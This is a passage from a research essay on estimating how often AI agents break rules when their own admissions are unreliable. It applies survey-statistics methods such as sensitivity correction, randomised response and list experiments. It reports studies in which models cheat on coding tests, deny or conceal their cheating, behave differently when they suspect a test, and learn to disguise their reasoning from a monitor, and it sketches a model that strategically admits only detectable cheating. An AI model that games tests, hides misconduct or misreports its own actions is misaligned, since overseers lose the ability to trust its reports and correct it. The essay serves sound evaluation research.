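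These findings are compatible, because a preference can influence behaviour without showing how often the behaviour occurs. A model that prefers one charity to another may work harder for it and still give a useless answer about how often it would cheat. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, asking which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behaviour gave a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.04 for asking about the rate directly. Such comparisons contain some information, but they only rank situations, and a prevalence estimate needs the rate itself. The information also may not be specific to the model, since general knowledge of AI assistants could produce the same ranking.

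### Do questionnaires miss what agents do?

Safety questionnaires usually describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are a poor guide to how agents built on the same model behave. An agent also has a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a stream of information. Judging an agent's safety from a questionnaire means assuming that the answers carry over to the model inside a scaffold and that they hold across the situations the agent will meet.

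In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells the model that its developer will retire it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might learn this from an office email about an upgrade, among messages about lunch and new research papers. Nobody would offer self-copying as an option. The agent would have to copy itself through many small actions, with feedback after each, and it could use its memory to form and revise a plan.

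The answers could still be informative if the model reacted to the description just as it would to the real situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt this, partly because models can often recognise tests and behave differently in them. The answers could also be informative if the model knew how it would act and reported this truthfully. They doubt that a model knows this, because no record of its own behaviour exists when its training begins. They also doubt that it would report truthfully, because models sometimes deceive, tell users what they want to hear, or play a role.

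There is good evidence that agents behave differently from the models inside them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models usually refused harmful requests but often carried them out when they had a scaffold. Ozer and Nti similarly found that GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every shortcut in written dilemmas but cheated in most coding episodes. Some of the other evidence is weaker. For example, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which tools made models more accurate, but this is evidence of capability and doesn't show whether agents misbehave more than their answers suggest.

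The scaffold can't be the only problem, however. Blandfort and Pawar's study tested whether models abandon correct answers and whether they pick wrong ones for points. Neither test involves a scaffold, but the predictions models made from a description had correlations of only 0.03 and 0.02 with their behavior. When models saw the exact items, the correlation averaged 0.31 in the five evaluations without long agentic tasks and 0.14 in the four with them. The difference fits the argument about scaffolds, but the predictions were poor even without one.

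The same study gives more reason to doubt models' self-knowledge than their honesty. The flattering bias suggests that models distort their reports, but asking about AI agents in general removed much of this bias without revealing any knowledge specific to the model. Dishonesty is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also argue that answers which change with the wording can't be reliably correct. One example is the fall in Gemini's prediction from 75% to 0%. But Blandfort and Pawar found that repeated answers to the same question were very consistent, with reliabilities between 0.8 and 0.95, so a team that only repeats its question won't notice the effect of wording.

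This critique is a strong reason not to take the answers at face value, but the team can still correct them, even if many are false denials, as long as it knows the error rates and J isn't zero. To measure those rates, the team would have to compare the answers with how agents behave in the scaffolds it cares about.

This is hardly feasible for rare and catastrophic behaviour. Even if a model never misbehaves in testing, the team needs about 30,000 episodes to establish with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000, and must repeat this for each model in the validation set.

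## Whether an AI system's self-report can have a fixed error rate

The correction formula treats Se and Sp as fixed properties of a self-report, as if it were a thermometer that always reads half a degree too high. This assumes four things:

1. Given what an agent did, there is some probability that it will report having done it.
2. That probability is stable over the episodes that the survey counts.
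3. A team can estimate it from cases where it knows the truth.
4. Those cases resemble the ones where it doesn't.

For many laboratory tests, all four are close enough to true. They are less safe to assume for a language model, because its developer can change it overnight and it can often detect testing.

### Whether there is a rate at all

If a team holds the model version, its settings, the question and the mix of tasks constant, and then runs enough episodes, the share of rule-breaking episodes that end in an admission will settle at some value. A language model's self-reports can therefore have a fixed error rate under those conditions, even if the model has no settled habit of confessing and simply produces whatever text the situation makes likely. This rate is easier to study in models than in people, because a team can question the same model thousands of times without it remembering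 the earlier attempts.

However, that value is an average, so it depends on which cases it includes, as the spectrum effect showed for medical tests. Medical writers disagree about how much this matters. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as inherently stable for practical purposes. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* objects that "the individuals who have the disease" has no definite meaning until someone specifies their population.

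For a self-report, the average is

Se = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

where each s is the sensitivity for one kind of episode, such as those from a particular model, and each w is that kind's share of all rule-breaking. The average can therefore change even if every s stays the same. In the coding experiment by Ozer and Nti, half the episodes included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. The notice had very different effects on the five models that cheated:

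| Model | Share of cheating clearly disclosed | Cheating episodes without the notice | Cheating episodes with the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 58 | 45 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 36% | 41 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29% | 40 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 84% | 57 | 26 |

Kimi K3, which had by far the highest disclosure rate, cheated less than half as often with the notice. If each model's disclosure rate stayed at the figure in the table, the notice would still lower overall sensitivity from 33% to 27%. A team could adjust for this if it knew each model's share of the cheating, but those shares are part of what the survey is meant to find out.

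### What makes the rate move

Sensitivity doesn't have to be the same in every episode, since internal validation on a random sample measures the average that the formula uses. Stability matters when the team reuses a rate from last month, another model or a differently worded question.

An AI system's error rate can change within months when a new version is released. Ozer and colleagues' figures put limits on how often a keyword search found a mention of the faulty test in each Claude version's reports after cheating. The share was at most 32% for Sonnet 4.6 (released in February 2026), at least 67% for Opus 4.8 (May) and between 38% and 63% for Sonnet 5 (June). The next version, Opus 5, cheated in only one of 60 episodes, so its sensitivity can't be estimated from this experiment. Other versions in the family were also a poor guide to a version's cheating rate. Predictions from their average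 missed by 23.5 percentage points on average, compared with 26.8 for predictions that didn't use the family.

A model can also change without a new name. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) questioned chatbots every day. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days in September it said August. On those days its comments were 16% longer and its ratings of proposed reforms shifted, which suggests that users were getting a different model or configuration. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its October 2025 tests of ChatGPT-5 with another benchmark's results from August. Negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones by about ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had reversed. The older ChatGPT-4o gave similar results both times, so the reversal is less likely to come from differences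 in how the two teams ran the test.

A model's answers also depend on the question and its place in the conversation. Ozer and Nti found that models chose a dishonest or harmful shortcut in 1 of 700 written dilemmas when answering as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when told to assume human-like impulses. The study also had models choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. A sentence about being under pressure made them discount the later sum 2.8 times as steeply in a fresh conversation, but 12.6 times as steeply when it followed their earlier answers. An agent surveyed straight after its task is also answering partway through a conversation, so error rates measured in fresh conversations may not apply to it.

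An AI system's self-report can also change with its reasoning setting. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered one question about forbidden tools with reasoning on and refused it with reasoning off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful, and then asked them questions such as whether they would take resources their task didn't need. With reasoning on, even the version trained on three-quarters harmful advice gave answers indistinguishable from those of the version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A survey run with reasoning on would not have detected most of that change.

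A model can sometimes report a change that training has made to its behaviour. The models that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code, for example, could describe their new tendency. Kaplan argues that asking a model about itself can't detect such a change, because the altered parameters also produce the answer, but this is too strong as a general rule. Still, an update can change both the behaviour and the way the model reports it, so error rates from before the update need rechecking.

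### Training a model on its own record

Training a model to describe its own record correctly is an obvious remedy for inaccurate self-reports, but the training can change the behavior the model is describing. Blandfort and Pawar measured four models' tendency to agree, trained each model to predict its own measurements, and then measured the tendency again. The training had changed it, so the models had learned to predict measurements that were out of date. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem.

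The next table shows how closely the trained models' predictions matched their behaviour before and after the training (1 is a perfect correlation), and how much that behaviour changed.

| Model | Match with old behaviour | Match with new behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
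| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but on these figures that description fits Qwen better, since Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour more closely than its old. All four models predicted themselves better after training than before, so the problem doesn't make such training useless. A developer could repeat the cycle until another round no longer changed the behaviour, and Gemma had nearly reached that point after one round. But every round produces a slightly different model, so the developer has to measure its error rates again.

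### When validation looks like a test

Teams usually know what an agent did in an episode because they built the episode, with a planted shortcut and a program that records whether the agent takes it. If the agent recognises the episode as a test, it may answer differently than it would in ordinary use.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It measured how often a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and in each family of closed models the newest did best. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the scores don't show how often they think about whether they are being tested during a task.

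Evidence on whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of dangerous tasks when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% when it didn't. The reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2 contained no sign of suspicion. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Agents with opportunities to cheat did so in 74.6% of episodes when they voiced suspicion of an honesty test and in 62.3% when they didn't. Those totals combine different agents and tasks, so the difference may partly reflect which agents tend to talk about tests.

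Suspicion of being tested may change a model's behaviour in either direction, depending on what the model guesses the test rewards. In one *SayDo* episode, a model considered refusing a hazardous instruction, reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which manipulating models' internal representations of being tested changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. It also cites a study in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator withheld its alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

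These studies measure how often a model misbehaves, but the correction depends on how often it admits misbehaving. If suspecting a test only makes a model cheat less, prevalence is lower in the validation episodes, but the error rates still apply to ordinary work. The correction fails if suspicion also makes the model more willing to confess. Suppose an agent admits 60% of its cheating when it suspects an honesty test but only 30% in ordinary work, where it cheats in 20% of episodes. If specificity is 98% in both settings, the agent reports cheating in 7.6% of ordinary episodes. Correcting that figure with the 60% sensitivity gives a prevalence of 9.7%, less than half the true 20%.

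A survey that only describes behaviour in tests avoids this problem, because its episodes and its validation cases are equally artificial. To make claims about ordinary use, the team needs validation cases from ordinary use, where it has to find the violations itself.

### Selection by concealment

Reviewers mostly find the violations that were badly hidden. If agents that hide violations well are also more likely to deny them, the known cases will make agents look more candid than they are.

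Suppose agents break the rules in 300 of 1,000 episodes, carelessly in 150 and carefully in the other 150. Reviewers find 90% of the careless violations and 20% of the careful ones. When asked, agents admit 80% of the careless violations and 10% of the careful ones.

| | Violations | Reviewers find | Agents admit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 150 | 135 | 120 | 108 |
| Careful | 150 | 30 | 15 | 3 |
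| Total | 300 | 165 | 135 | 111 |

The true sensitivity is 135/300, or 45%, but among the violations that reviewers know about, it is 111/165, or 67%. If agents also make false admissions in 2% of the 700 honest episodes, the survey will collect 149 admissions. With a sensitivity of 67% and the correct specificity of 98%, the formula gives a prevalence of 20% instead of the true 30%.

The corrected prevalence is even lower if the team also takes specificity from its reviewers. The team would then count the 135 violations the reviewers missed as honest episodes, and the 24 admissions among them as false. Specificity would appear to be 95.4%, and the corrected prevalence would be 16.5%. That is exactly the share of episodes in which the reviewers found a violation, so the self-reports would have added nothing to the estimate.

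Medical studies that recruit only obvious cases have a milder form of this problem. An infection doesn't adapt to avoid the study, but training can make a model's misconduct harder to detect. Kaplan describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever a monitor that read its reasoning caught it misbehaving. The model went on misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent.

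There is also direct evidence that a lie detector's accuracy on one kind of known lie can poorly predict its accuracy on another. The three detectors that did poorly on the models Cooney and colleagues had trained to conceal something, with median balanced accuracies of 50–65%, reached 81–85% on models simply told to lie. The trained set excluded lies that leave no trace in a model's reasoning, and these may be even harder to detect.

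Selection can also make accuracy look too low. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, 67% of a scorer's positive labels after a neutral prompt were correct in a sample weighted towards difficult answers, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. A team that mostly investigates complaints about false reports could similarly make agents look less candid than they are. But reviewers who search logs for misconduct will find more of the obvious cases, so they probably overestimate sensitivity.

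Planted shortcuts avoid this selection, because software can record every agent that takes one, even if the agent hides it well. But this method covers only the shortcuts that somebody thought to plant. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score on their benchmark shows only that an agent didn't take those particular shortcuts.

### Two models with the same sensitivity

The same correction works whatever causes a model to deny cheating, but the cause strongly affects how long the correction stays valid. For example, two models might each cheat in 20% of episodes and admit to half of those. The first admits to all the cheating that its log still shows, but the software that shortens the log deletes half of the evidence. The second has a complete log and conceals half of the cheating. If both have a specificity of 98%, correcting the survey with that figure and a sensitivity of 50% gives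 the right cheating rate for each.

Suppose something changes, but both models keep cheating at the same rate and the team still uses the old sensitivity of 50%. The new sensitivities below are invented.

| Change | Forgetful model: new Se | Corrected prevalence | Concealing model: new Se | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Agents see their full log before answering | 95% | 39% | 50% | 20% |
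| Tasks become longer | 30% | 12% | 50% | 20% |
| The developer announces that it will retire models that admit cheating | 50% | 20% | 10% | 3% |

If the team had recorded only whether each answer was true, they could not have worked out which model was which from validation data collected before the change, however much they had.

Training could be even more misleading. Suppose reviewers catch half of all cheating, and the developer penalises every denial the reviewers can disprove. The concealing model might learn to admit the cases that reviewers would catch and deny the rest. Its true sensitivity would still be 50%, but its sensitivity in the validation data would be 100%. The corrected prevalence would fall from 20% to about 10%, and the developer would seem to have excellent evidence that the training had worked.

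Reading a model's reasoning can help distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting. In Ozer and Nti's study, it showed that nearly all the cheating agents had noticed the conflict. The distinction is harder to make when the questions are about a model's tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar tried incentives, promises of anonymity and methods that let a model answer deniably, but could not fully separate the two explanations. They point out that a sincere but mistaken self-description and a consistent lie can produce the same transcript.

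### One model is one respondent

A survey of 1,000 people has 1,000 respondents, but one model that answers 1,000 times is still a single respondent. The standard formula for clustered samples puts a number on this. If each model supplies m episodes and a share ρ of the total variation lies between models, the effective sample size is the number of episodes divided by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

In the cheating data from Ozer and colleagues, about 12% of the variation was between families and 30% was between versions of the same family, so ρ is about 0.42. Their 2,640 episodes from 44 versions therefore estimate how often models in general cheat about as precisely as 100 independent episodes would. If admissions cluster in the same way, 1,000 answers from one model are equivalent to 2.4 independent answers, and a million answers from that model would be equivalent to no more than that.

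Rewording a question many times has the same limitation. In two of the tests, Kaplan wrote six versions of each question, making 180 items per test, but treated them as 30 independent questions because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree.

A prior for an unfamiliar model therefore depends mainly on how many models researchers have already studied. An analyst who treated Ozer and Nti's 467 cheating episodes from five models as independent cases would get a 95% interval from 26% to 35% for the rate of clear disclosure. But an ordinary 95% prediction interval for a sixth model, based on the five models' rates, runs from 0% to 100%. Studying twenty more models might narrow that interval, but another thousand episodes from each of the five would hardly do so.

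None of this matters if the survey concerns a single model. A developer that wants to know how often its current model cheats can treat 1,000 independent episodes as 1,000 observations of that model. The resulting estimate can be very useful, because one model version may carry out millions of tasks, but it stops applying when the developer replaces the model.

### How far the comparison with people goes

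Defenders of the correction can reply that human self-reports drift too. People's answers change from one decade to the next, as the growing error in the Irish obesity surveys shows, and people may tell an interviewer something different from what they write on a form. Epidemiologists still use self-reports, but they measure the errors again and widen their priors.

Much of this carries over to AI. Blandfort and Pawar compared their list of ways a model's self-prediction can fail with the four stages of answering a survey question, described in the first section. Each human stage had a counterpart in the list, but some of the AI failures had no human equivalent. For example, a model may have learned what it "is like" from descriptions of other AI systems, whereas people don't get their self-image from reading about the other people in the survey.

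A human population changes gradually, and one person's change of mind barely affects the average. But when a developer updates a model, every copy changes at once, so the errors move together and don't cancel out. The developer can also train the model on the exact survey question, a kind of control that no health ministry has over its respondents.

In other ways, AI surveys have an advantage over health surveys. A team can save an open-weight model and question it again years later, randomly assign thousands of episodes to different wordings, and often keep a complete log of what the agent did. With that much control, the team can realistically measure the error rates for one model, one question and one mix of tasks more precisely than is possible in most health surveys. The team should record the model version, question wording, reasoning setting and task mix alongside the rates, and measure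 the rates again when any of these changes.

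## Question designs that build in a known error rate

The methods described so far require the survey team to measure its question's error rates, and to measure them again whenever the model changes. Survey researchers have also invented questions whose error rates they choose in advance. They add noise to every answer so that one answer reveals little about the person who gave it. They hope this will lead people to answer truthfully.

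### Randomised response

The oldest design comes from Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965). Each person gets a spinner that points to group A with a known probability and to group B otherwise. The person spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to the group they belong to. Members of either group can answer "yes", so the interviewer can't tell which group the person is in.

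In a survey of agents, the device would choose between two statements. With probability d it would pick "I broke the rules", and otherwise "I kept the rules", and the agent would answer true or false. An agent that broke the rules and follows the procedure answers "true" with probability d, so sensitivity is d. An agent that kept them answers "false" with probability d, so specificity is d as well. Youden's J is then 2d − 1, and the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes

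π = (p* + d − 1) / (2d − 1).

This is the estimator that Warner derived, 13 years before Rogan and Gladen published theirs.

Suppose d is 75% and agents break the rules in 300 of 1,000 episodes. The agents answer "true" in about 225 of those 300 episodes and about 175 of the other 700. The apparent prevalence is 40%, which corrects to (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50 = 30%. The team can make this correction without validating any answers, provided the agents followed the procedure.

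The price is precision. The next table keeps the same 1,000 episodes and varies d:

| d | "True" answers | Share of "true" answers from agents that broke the rules | Standard error | Episodes needed to match a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a direct question) | 30% | 100% | 1.4 points | 1,000 |
| 90% | 34% | 79% | 1.9 points | 1,670 |
| 75% | 40% | 56% | 3.1 points | 4,570 |
| 60% | 46% | 39% | 7.9 points | 29,600 |

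When d is 50%, J is zero and a "true" answer gives no information about the agent. The design works much worse for rare behaviour. With d at 75% and a true prevalence of 2%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, which is larger than the prevalence itself.

The spinner's added variance is worth accepting only if enough people would lie when asked directly. Warner gives an example with 1,000 people, 60% of whom belong to the sensitive group, where a tenth of that group denies it when asked directly. Direct questioning then underestimates the group's share by 6 percentage points on average. Compared with direct questioning, a spinner set at 70% cuts the mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) by 60%, while one set at 60% raises it by 62%. These figures assume that everybody tells the truth once the spinner protects them, which Warner leaves as an empirical question.

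In a later version, called forced response, the randomizing device determines some of the answers. *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen, 2010) describes a form that uses two dice. The person must say "yes" if the total is 2 to 4 and "no" if it is 11 or 12, and otherwise answers truthfully. This gives a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 83% and a J of 0.75. In the example above, the standard error would be 2.1 points, but each answer would reveal more about the agent, because 70% of the "yes" answers would come from agents that broke the rules.

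The designed error rates hold only if respondents follow the dice. Peeters and colleagues note that some people answer "no" whatever the dice show. The guilty fear that a "yes" will identify them, and the innocent don't want to look guilty. Suppose all 300 rule-breaking agents did this while the other 700 followed the dice. The survey would get 11.7% "yes" answers, fewer than the 16.7% that the dice alone should produce, and the corrected prevalence would be −6.7%, which the team could at least see was impossible. If only half of the 300 disobeyed, the corrected prevalence would be 11.7%, which is plausible but far below the true 30%.

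### List experiments

A list experiment needs no randomizing device. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) uses an example from 1991, in which interviewers read one random group of Americans a list of three things that might upset them, such as a higher petrol tax, and asked only how many items upset them. Another group heard the same list plus "a black family moving next door to you". The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people upset by the added item.

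Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, work through a survey on vote buying after Kenya's 2007 election. The control list had four items, such as meeting a politician in person. The published counts average 1.73 for that list and 1.93 for a list that added "You received money from a party or politician", so an estimated 20% of voters received money. With 622 and 653 people in the two groups, the 95% interval runs from 11% to 30%. A third group's list instead added an item about voting for a party because of the money, which gave an estimate of 23%. More people can't have sold their vote than received money for it, so the gap must be noise or a failure of the method.

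The method makes two assumptions. The first is that there is no design effect, meaning that adding the sensitive item doesn't change people's total for the other items. Blair and Imai warn that this can fail when people judge the items against each other, since a higher petrol tax may seem less upsetting next to something worse. The second is that people count the sensitive item truthfully. This is doubtful for anyone to whom every item applies, because answering "four out of four" reveals that the sensitive item applies to them.

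Random answers also bias the estimate towards 50%, as An and Liu (2020) show in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*. People who pick a number at random average half an item more on the longer list because it has one more possible answer. If 10% of answers in both groups are random, a trait that nobody has appears to have a prevalence of 5%. An and Liu tested the assumptions on data from five recent articles and found violations in most of the applications.

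List experiments are also noisy. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with typical control items, the estimate has about 14 times the variance of one from a direct question, so matching the precision of a direct survey of 2,000 people would take 28,000. According to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 people is more accurate only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points. In the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues reviewed, the bias was typically below 10 points, so a direct question is often the better choice when surveying people.

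That argument is weaker for AI. Agents' reports on their own cheating and unread files often had sensitivities below 40%, which can bias a raw rate by tens of percentage points. A noisy method would be worth using if it removed the denials, because it is easy to run extra episodes to offset the noise.

### Does a model have anything to fear?

Both designs are meant for respondents who would tell the truth if it were safe. According to Blair and colleagues, the sensitivity of a topic biases an answer only if four conditions all hold: the respondent has somebody in mind, thinks this person could find out the answer, thinks they prefer a particular answer, and expects some bad consequence from giving a different one. Randomising or counting works by removing the belief that anybody could find out.

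Suppose a model denies cheating because it expects developers to retrain models that admit it. These designs hide which respondents cheated but reveal how many did. This protects each person in a survey of 1,000 people, but if the respondents are 1,000 episodes of one model, the model would want to hide the total, since developers would retrain the whole model. A model that understood the design well enough to trust it would probably understand this too. Surveying many models once each would protect them individually, but with 44 models and d at 75%, the standard error would be about 15 points.

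A model may also deny things out of habit, because training rewarded denials, rather than because it expects an admission to have bad consequences. Protection from those consequences would then give it no reason to answer differently. An unusually worded question might still get a different answer, because the habit may be tied to the usual wording. But any other odd wording might have the same effect, and the team would have to validate the new answers like the old ones.

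Neither design helps if a model has no record of what it did. Suppose agents cheat in 30% of episodes, but a shortened log has removed the evidence from half of those. Truthful answers to Warner's procedure would then give an estimate of 15%. The designed error rates cover only how the agent reports what is in its record, and they put no limit on how often that record omits or misstates what the agent did. Blair and colleagues likewise distinguish memory failures from sensitivity bias.

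The random device must also lie outside the model. If the team tells a model to imagine a spinner, nothing fixes the probability at 75%, and the model could settle on whichever statement allows the more flattering answer. Software should make the draw and put the chosen statement in the prompt. But Warner's interviewer couldn't see the spinner, whereas a team that runs the software can record every draw and often read the model's reasoning. The model has only the team's word that nobody will look. (A team that doesn't need the secrecy can put the recorded draws to use, by checking on harmless questions with known answers whether the model follows the device at all.)

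### A list experiment on opinions

In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a list experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The control list had two true statements (the Earth revolves around the Sun, dolphins are mammals) and two false ones (two plus two equals five, the Earth is flat). Each longer list added one statement, that torture, mass surveillance, a first nuclear strike or discrimination "can sometimes be justified". Each model was given every list 100 times, with the statements in random order, and reported how many it agreed with.

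A model might report a higher number only because the list is longer. To test for this, Chupilkin added "The Sun rises in the West" instead of a sensitive claim, and all three models' counts stayed the same. The surveillance claim raised the count for every model. The other three claims raised it for Sonnet and Gemini but had almost no effect on GPT-5.

Chupilkin also asked the models about each claim directly, 100 times as a yes-or-no question and 100 times on a scale from 0 to 100. When asked yes or no, Sonnet endorsed none of the claims, while Gemini and GPT-5 endorsed only surveillance. On the scale, the only ratings above 50 were those two models' ratings of surveillance. Sonnet and Gemini therefore agreed with claims in the list that they did not endorse when asked directly. Chupilkin reads this as hidden approval, but cautions that it doesn't reveal a fundamental belief that governs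 everything the model does.

The experiment shows that the question format changes the models' answers. It is much weaker evidence that the models were hiding something, because the lists did not conceal their answers. Anybody who knows that exactly two of the four control statements are true can tell that a count of three includes the sensitive statement. A habit tied to direct questions is therefore a more likely explanation for the change than an attempt to conceal something.

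The statement about the Sun is also an easy control because it is plainly false. It rules out a general tendency to count higher on longer lists, but a model may count debatable statements, such as one about whether torture can ever be justified, less consistently. A better control would be debatable but harmless, such as "Breaking a promise can sometimes be justified". If the list and the direct question gave matching results for that claim but not for torture, the sensitivity of the topic would be a more convincing explanation for the mismatch.

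### A list experiment checked against behaviour

*Hidden Topics* asked about opinions, which can't be checked against a log, so it can't show whether the list or the direct question came closer to how the models would act. Blandfort and Pawar had measurements of behaviour to compare with the models' answers. They ran a list experiment on the six smaller models in their study, covering four of the nine evaluations: giving in to a user's objections, picking wrong answers for points, breaking airline policies and using forbidden tools. For each situation, each model reported 100 times how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, with and without the behaviour of interest on the list.

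The list experiment's estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with the models' measured rates (interval −0.09 to +0.10). That interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a very weak relationship, so too few runs can't explain the failure. The list experiment used about half of the study's model calls for predictions, and Blandfort and Pawar did not extend it to the larger models.

A correlation would not detect a list's effect if the list raised models' admissions uniformly. Such a shift could matter for a prevalence survey, but the study's other attempts to reduce denials are discouraging. Prompts that pushed models towards more non-zero answers consistently made those answers track behaviour less well.

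Blandfort and Pawar also tried randomised response, which worked for one model on one evaluation. The model's answers about giving in to users correlated at 0.47 with its behaviour, once other data had shown which direction to read them in. But the information came from how often the model chose the deniable answer, not from honest disclosure. Because the model was not following the procedure, the designed error rates did not apply, and Warner's formula would have given a meaningless figure. Promising anonymity and asking questions in the third person did not change the denials.

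These results are consistent with Chupilkin's. A model can agree with a claim about torture without knowing how it would behave itself, so a new format can change that answer. But a model needs self-knowledge to predict how often it will use a forbidden tool, and the same models mostly lacked it even when they saw the exact test items. Concealment remains possible, but a method that only makes admissions safer should fail in this way if the models lack that self-knowledge.

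Neither study asked agents about something they had just done. Ignorance would be less of an obstacle for an agent with its full log at hand. The team could ask how many of five actions the agent took during the task, with "edited the test file" as the fifth, and compare the counts with the log. It would have to choose the other four so that the number the agent takes varies between episodes, or the count would again reveal whether the agent edited the test file.

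## When to correct, when to audit and when to give bounds

A team can measure a self-report's error rates only in episodes where it knows what the agent did, and in those episodes it could count the violations instead. So before correcting the self-reports, the team should ask whether its checks would be more useful as validation data or as a direct count.

### The same checks, spent two ways

Lee and colleagues work this out for AI judges, and the mathematics is the same for self-reports. Suppose a team can afford to check m episodes, drawn at random. If it just counts the violations, the variance of its estimate is π(1 − π)/m. If it instead uses the checks to estimate Se and Sp, and then corrects a survey so large that its own sampling error is negligible, the variance is

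[π × Se(1 − Se) + (1 − π) × Sp(1 − Sp)] / (m × J²).

This is the earlier variance formula without the survey term, with πm rule-breaking and (1 − π)m honest episodes in the validation data. The correction is better if this variance is smaller than π(1 − π)/m. Since m cancels, a bigger budget doesn't change which method is better, at least once m is large enough for the formula to hold.

The condition is simplest when sensitivity and specificity are equal. Call both q. Then J = 2q − 1 and q(1 − q) = (1 − J²)/4, so the correction wins if

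J² ≥ 1 / (1 + 4π(1 − π)).

- At a prevalence of 50%, 4π(1 − π) is 1, so J must be at least √(1/2) = 0.707, and q at least 0.854.
- At 10%, it is 0.36, so J must be at least √(1/1.36) = 0.857, and q at least 0.93.
- At 2%, q must be at least 0.98.

Self-reports usually have fewer false admissions than false denials, so unequal error rates are more realistic than equal ones. With a specificity of 98%, sensitivity must reach about 68% at a prevalence of 10% and 70% at a prevalence of 50%. At a prevalence of 2%, no sensitivity is high enough, because uncertainty about the false admissions alone outweighs the sampling error of a direct count.

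Few instruments meet this condition. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena and none met it, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Among human self-reports, the Cambodian study of sex workers' answers about drug use would meet it comfortably, with a sensitivity of 89%, a specificity of 97% and a prevalence of 14%.

Most of the measured AI self-reports would fail. Even with no false admissions, sensitivity must be at least 1/(2 − π), which is never below 50%. Of the eighteen strict sensitivities in the earlier table (leaving out UI-TARS), only Kimi K3's, at 84%, is above 50%. Counting partial disclosures would raise three of the other models that Ozer and Nti tested to about 60%, but those models cheated in 65% to 86% of episodes, so they would need at least 74% to 88%. Kimi K3 would pass if its specificity were above about 90%, but nobody has measured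 it. Specificity is also unmeasured for Ghosh's Claude models, which disclosed all 55 of their cheats when asked for a full report. Statements about tendencies, which barely tracked behaviour in the studies by Blandfort and Pawar and Contreras, are much further from passing.

The comparison assumes that every check takes the same effort. This often isn't true for AI agents, since a program can label thousands of episodes that contain a planted shortcut with almost no effort, while somebody has to read the logs of ordinary work. The team can also choose how many of its planted episodes contain a violation. Lee and colleagues derive an approximately optimal mix, which is about three honest episodes for each dishonest one in the running example, where sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 98%. With 200 checks, this mix lowers the standard error of the correction from 2.9 points to 2.5. Counting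 violations in 200 random episodes gives a standard error of 2.0 points, so the audit is still better when every check takes equal effort. But if planted episodes take a hundredth of the effort to label, the correction can easily be more precise, provided agents answer questions about them as they do about ordinary ones.

### Using both the audit and the reports

A team that has audited a random sample can still use the other self-reports. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the admission rate in the whole survey and corrects it by the average error found in the audit.

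In the first table, agents admitted rule-breaking in 21.5% of 1,000 episodes. The team could question the agents in another 200 random episodes of the same work and also read the logs. If it found 24 denied violations and 7 false admissions, the reports would be too low by (24 − 7)/200, or 8.5 points. The team could then correct the estimate to 21.5% + 8.5% = 30% without calculating sensitivity or specificity.

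PPI, the Rogan–Gladen correction and a plain audit turn out to be versions of one formula:

estimate = violation rate in the audit + λ × (admission rate in the survey − admission rate in the audit).

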